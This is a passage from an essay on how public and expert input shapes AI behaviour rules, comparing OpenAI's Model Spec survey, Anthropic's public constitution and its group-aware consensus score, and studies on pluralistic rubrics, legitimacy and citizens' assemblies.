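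OpenAI's *Collective alignment* (2025) reports a similar effort to check the Model Spec, the company's public description of how its models should behave. Participants ranked four replies to each of several prompts. An AI model then ranked the same replies according to the Model Spec, and participants agreed with its rankings about 80% of the time. Disagreements were concentrated in political, sexual and graphic content and in criticism of conspiracy theories.

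| | Huang and colleagues | OpenAI |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Participants | 1,002 US adults, representative by age, gender, income and region | About 1,000 people in 19 countries, a third of them in the US |
| Who could not take part | People unfamiliar with generative AI | People who could not read English |
| Task | Propose rules and vote on them | Rank replies to 5 to 20 prompts and explain the choices |
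| Who chose the final changes | Researchers, using a cut-off for support | OpenAI, through internal review |
| What changed | An experimental model | The wording of the Model Spec |

OpenAI adopted some of the proposed changes, postponed others and rejected the rest for reasons of principle or practicality. The 80% figure is hard to interpret because the AI model that applied the Model Spec had already learned from data about human preferences. Its agreement with the participants may partly reflect that training rather than the Model Spec.

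A follow-up, *CoVal* (Hitzig, Gordon and colleagues, 2026), used rubrics that the same participants had helped to write. The full version keeps conflicting criteria, with about 15 per prompt, while the core version keeps at most four popular, compatible ones. In a test with 982 people, the two versions predicted the crowd's overall ranking of replies about equally well, matching it on 75% and 76% of comparisons.

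The core version may still lose something important. An overall ranking already gives minority opinions little influence, so a rubric can predict that ranking well even if it leaves those opinions out. Hitzig and colleagues acknowledge that the core version often reflects the biases of the dominant perspectives among their participants.

Researchers can also reuse existing surveys. In *PLURAL*, Agarwal, Shukla and colleagues (2026) turned answers to a values survey covering 92 countries into artificial training examples. This includes far more countries than either company's exercise did. But the respondents never judged the scenarios in those examples, so the labels' accuracy depends on how well the conversion reflects the respondents' values.

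### What a larger and more varied panel can't settle

The public can share a bias just as a profession can, and surveying more people doesn't remove it. If most people underestimate how dangerous false safety records are, a survey of a million people will give a precise measurement of that mistaken view.

A distribution also doesn't determine what the assistant should say. If the assistant always urged a report, it would agree with a randomly chosen panel member 67% of the time. If it urged a report two-thirds of the time, to mirror the split, it would agree only 56% of the time, and two users with the same problem would get opposite advice 44% of the time.

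The assistant could instead describe both positions. Fazelpour and Fleisher suggest balanced treatment when competing views are equally justified, and treatment in proportion to support when there is a justified consensus. To apply this rule, the developer has to judge how well justified each view is, and can't do that from the vote alone. Readers may not care much either way. In a study by Russo and colleagues, 100 people preferred replies that combined several perspectives over ordinary replies in only 51.6% of comparisons.

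When experts disagree because they imagined different facts, the best response is sometimes to ask the user about those facts. For example, if six ethicists imagined a company with a safe reporting channel and three imagined one that punishes whistleblowers, the assistant should ask the user which kind of company it is.

The people who design the procedure also decide much of the result. In the Anthropic exercise, participants submitted 1,127 statements, and 275 remained after the researchers removed duplicates and unsuitable entries. The researchers rejected one statement, that the AI should report illegal activity, as irrelevant because the model had no means of reporting anything. Their reason was sensible at the time, but the rejection meant that participants' support for the idea couldn't affect the constitution.

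The researchers then used a measure called group-aware consensus. Software sorted the participants into two groups according to how they had voted, and each statement's score was:

share of group A who agree × share of group B who agree

Suppose group A makes up 70% of the participants and group B the other 30%, and that 90% of group A and 50% of group B want the assistant to urge reports of false safety records. Overall support is 78%, so the rule would win a majority vote. But its score is 0.90 × 0.50, or 0.45, which is below the researchers' cut-off of about 0.72, so the constitution would leave it out. This measure gives a smaller group considerable power to block a rule, although *Alignment as Jurisprudence* (2026) describes the process as a kind of majority rule.

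Huang and colleagues chose the 0.72 cut-off so that the public constitution would contain 95 ideas, the same number as Anthropic's, not because it marks a morally important level of support. They are open about such choices and published their data, so other people can see what a different cut-off would have produced. Fazelpour and Fleisher have a more basic objection, that selecting rules for consensus removes disagreement even if it protects smaller groups from being outvoted.

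### Legitimacy and accuracy

A label is accurate if it captures its target, while a decision is legitimate if the people it affects have good reason to accept how it was made, even if they dislike the outcome. Nine ethicists could be right about the falsified record without having the authority to decide what millions of users will hear. Even a fair public vote, which could have that authority, might produce a bad rule.

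Some philosophers think legitimacy matters more here. Huang and colleagues cite Iason Gabriel, who argues that developers should look for principles that people widely consider fair, rather than for the true moral theory. This would explain why a developer might follow the public on a question that ethicists understand better, although it would not make the public's answer correct.

Even when labels are meant to capture public opinion, they can be accurate without giving the public any say in how they are used. For example, a company could secretly survey a perfect random sample, learn exactly what people want from an assistant, and then decide alone what to do with the answers.

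People's sense that a process is fair doesn't prove that it is legitimate either. *Scaling public input on AI policy with pluralistic agents* (Anthis, Burke and colleagues, 2026) tested three ways for 746 people to help divide a budget for AI safety. They joined a discussion with AI agents, let an agent interview them and speak for them, or gave their views to a single AI that wrote the policy. Most preferred to speak for themselves. Representation by an agent closed 82% of the gap in perceived fairness between the single AI and direct participation.

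In separate simulations, however, agents instructed to write longer messages or cooperate less had more influence. So did agents that spoke later or ran on a particular company's model. A participant who knew none of this could sincerely call the process fair even if someone with a wordier agent got more of the budget.

Who makes the final decision also matters. OpenAI says it is less likely to adopt public proposals that would change the higher-level rules in its Model Spec. It may have good safety reasons, but this means participants only advise the company. Landemore (2026), in *Let The People Set The Pace Of Frontier AI*, proposes a citizens' assembly that represents humanity's diversity and is independent of AI companies and national governments. Such an assembly would have a stronger claim to decide what an assistant tells its user about a falsified record, though its members would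 still need the engineers to explain how dangerous the record is.
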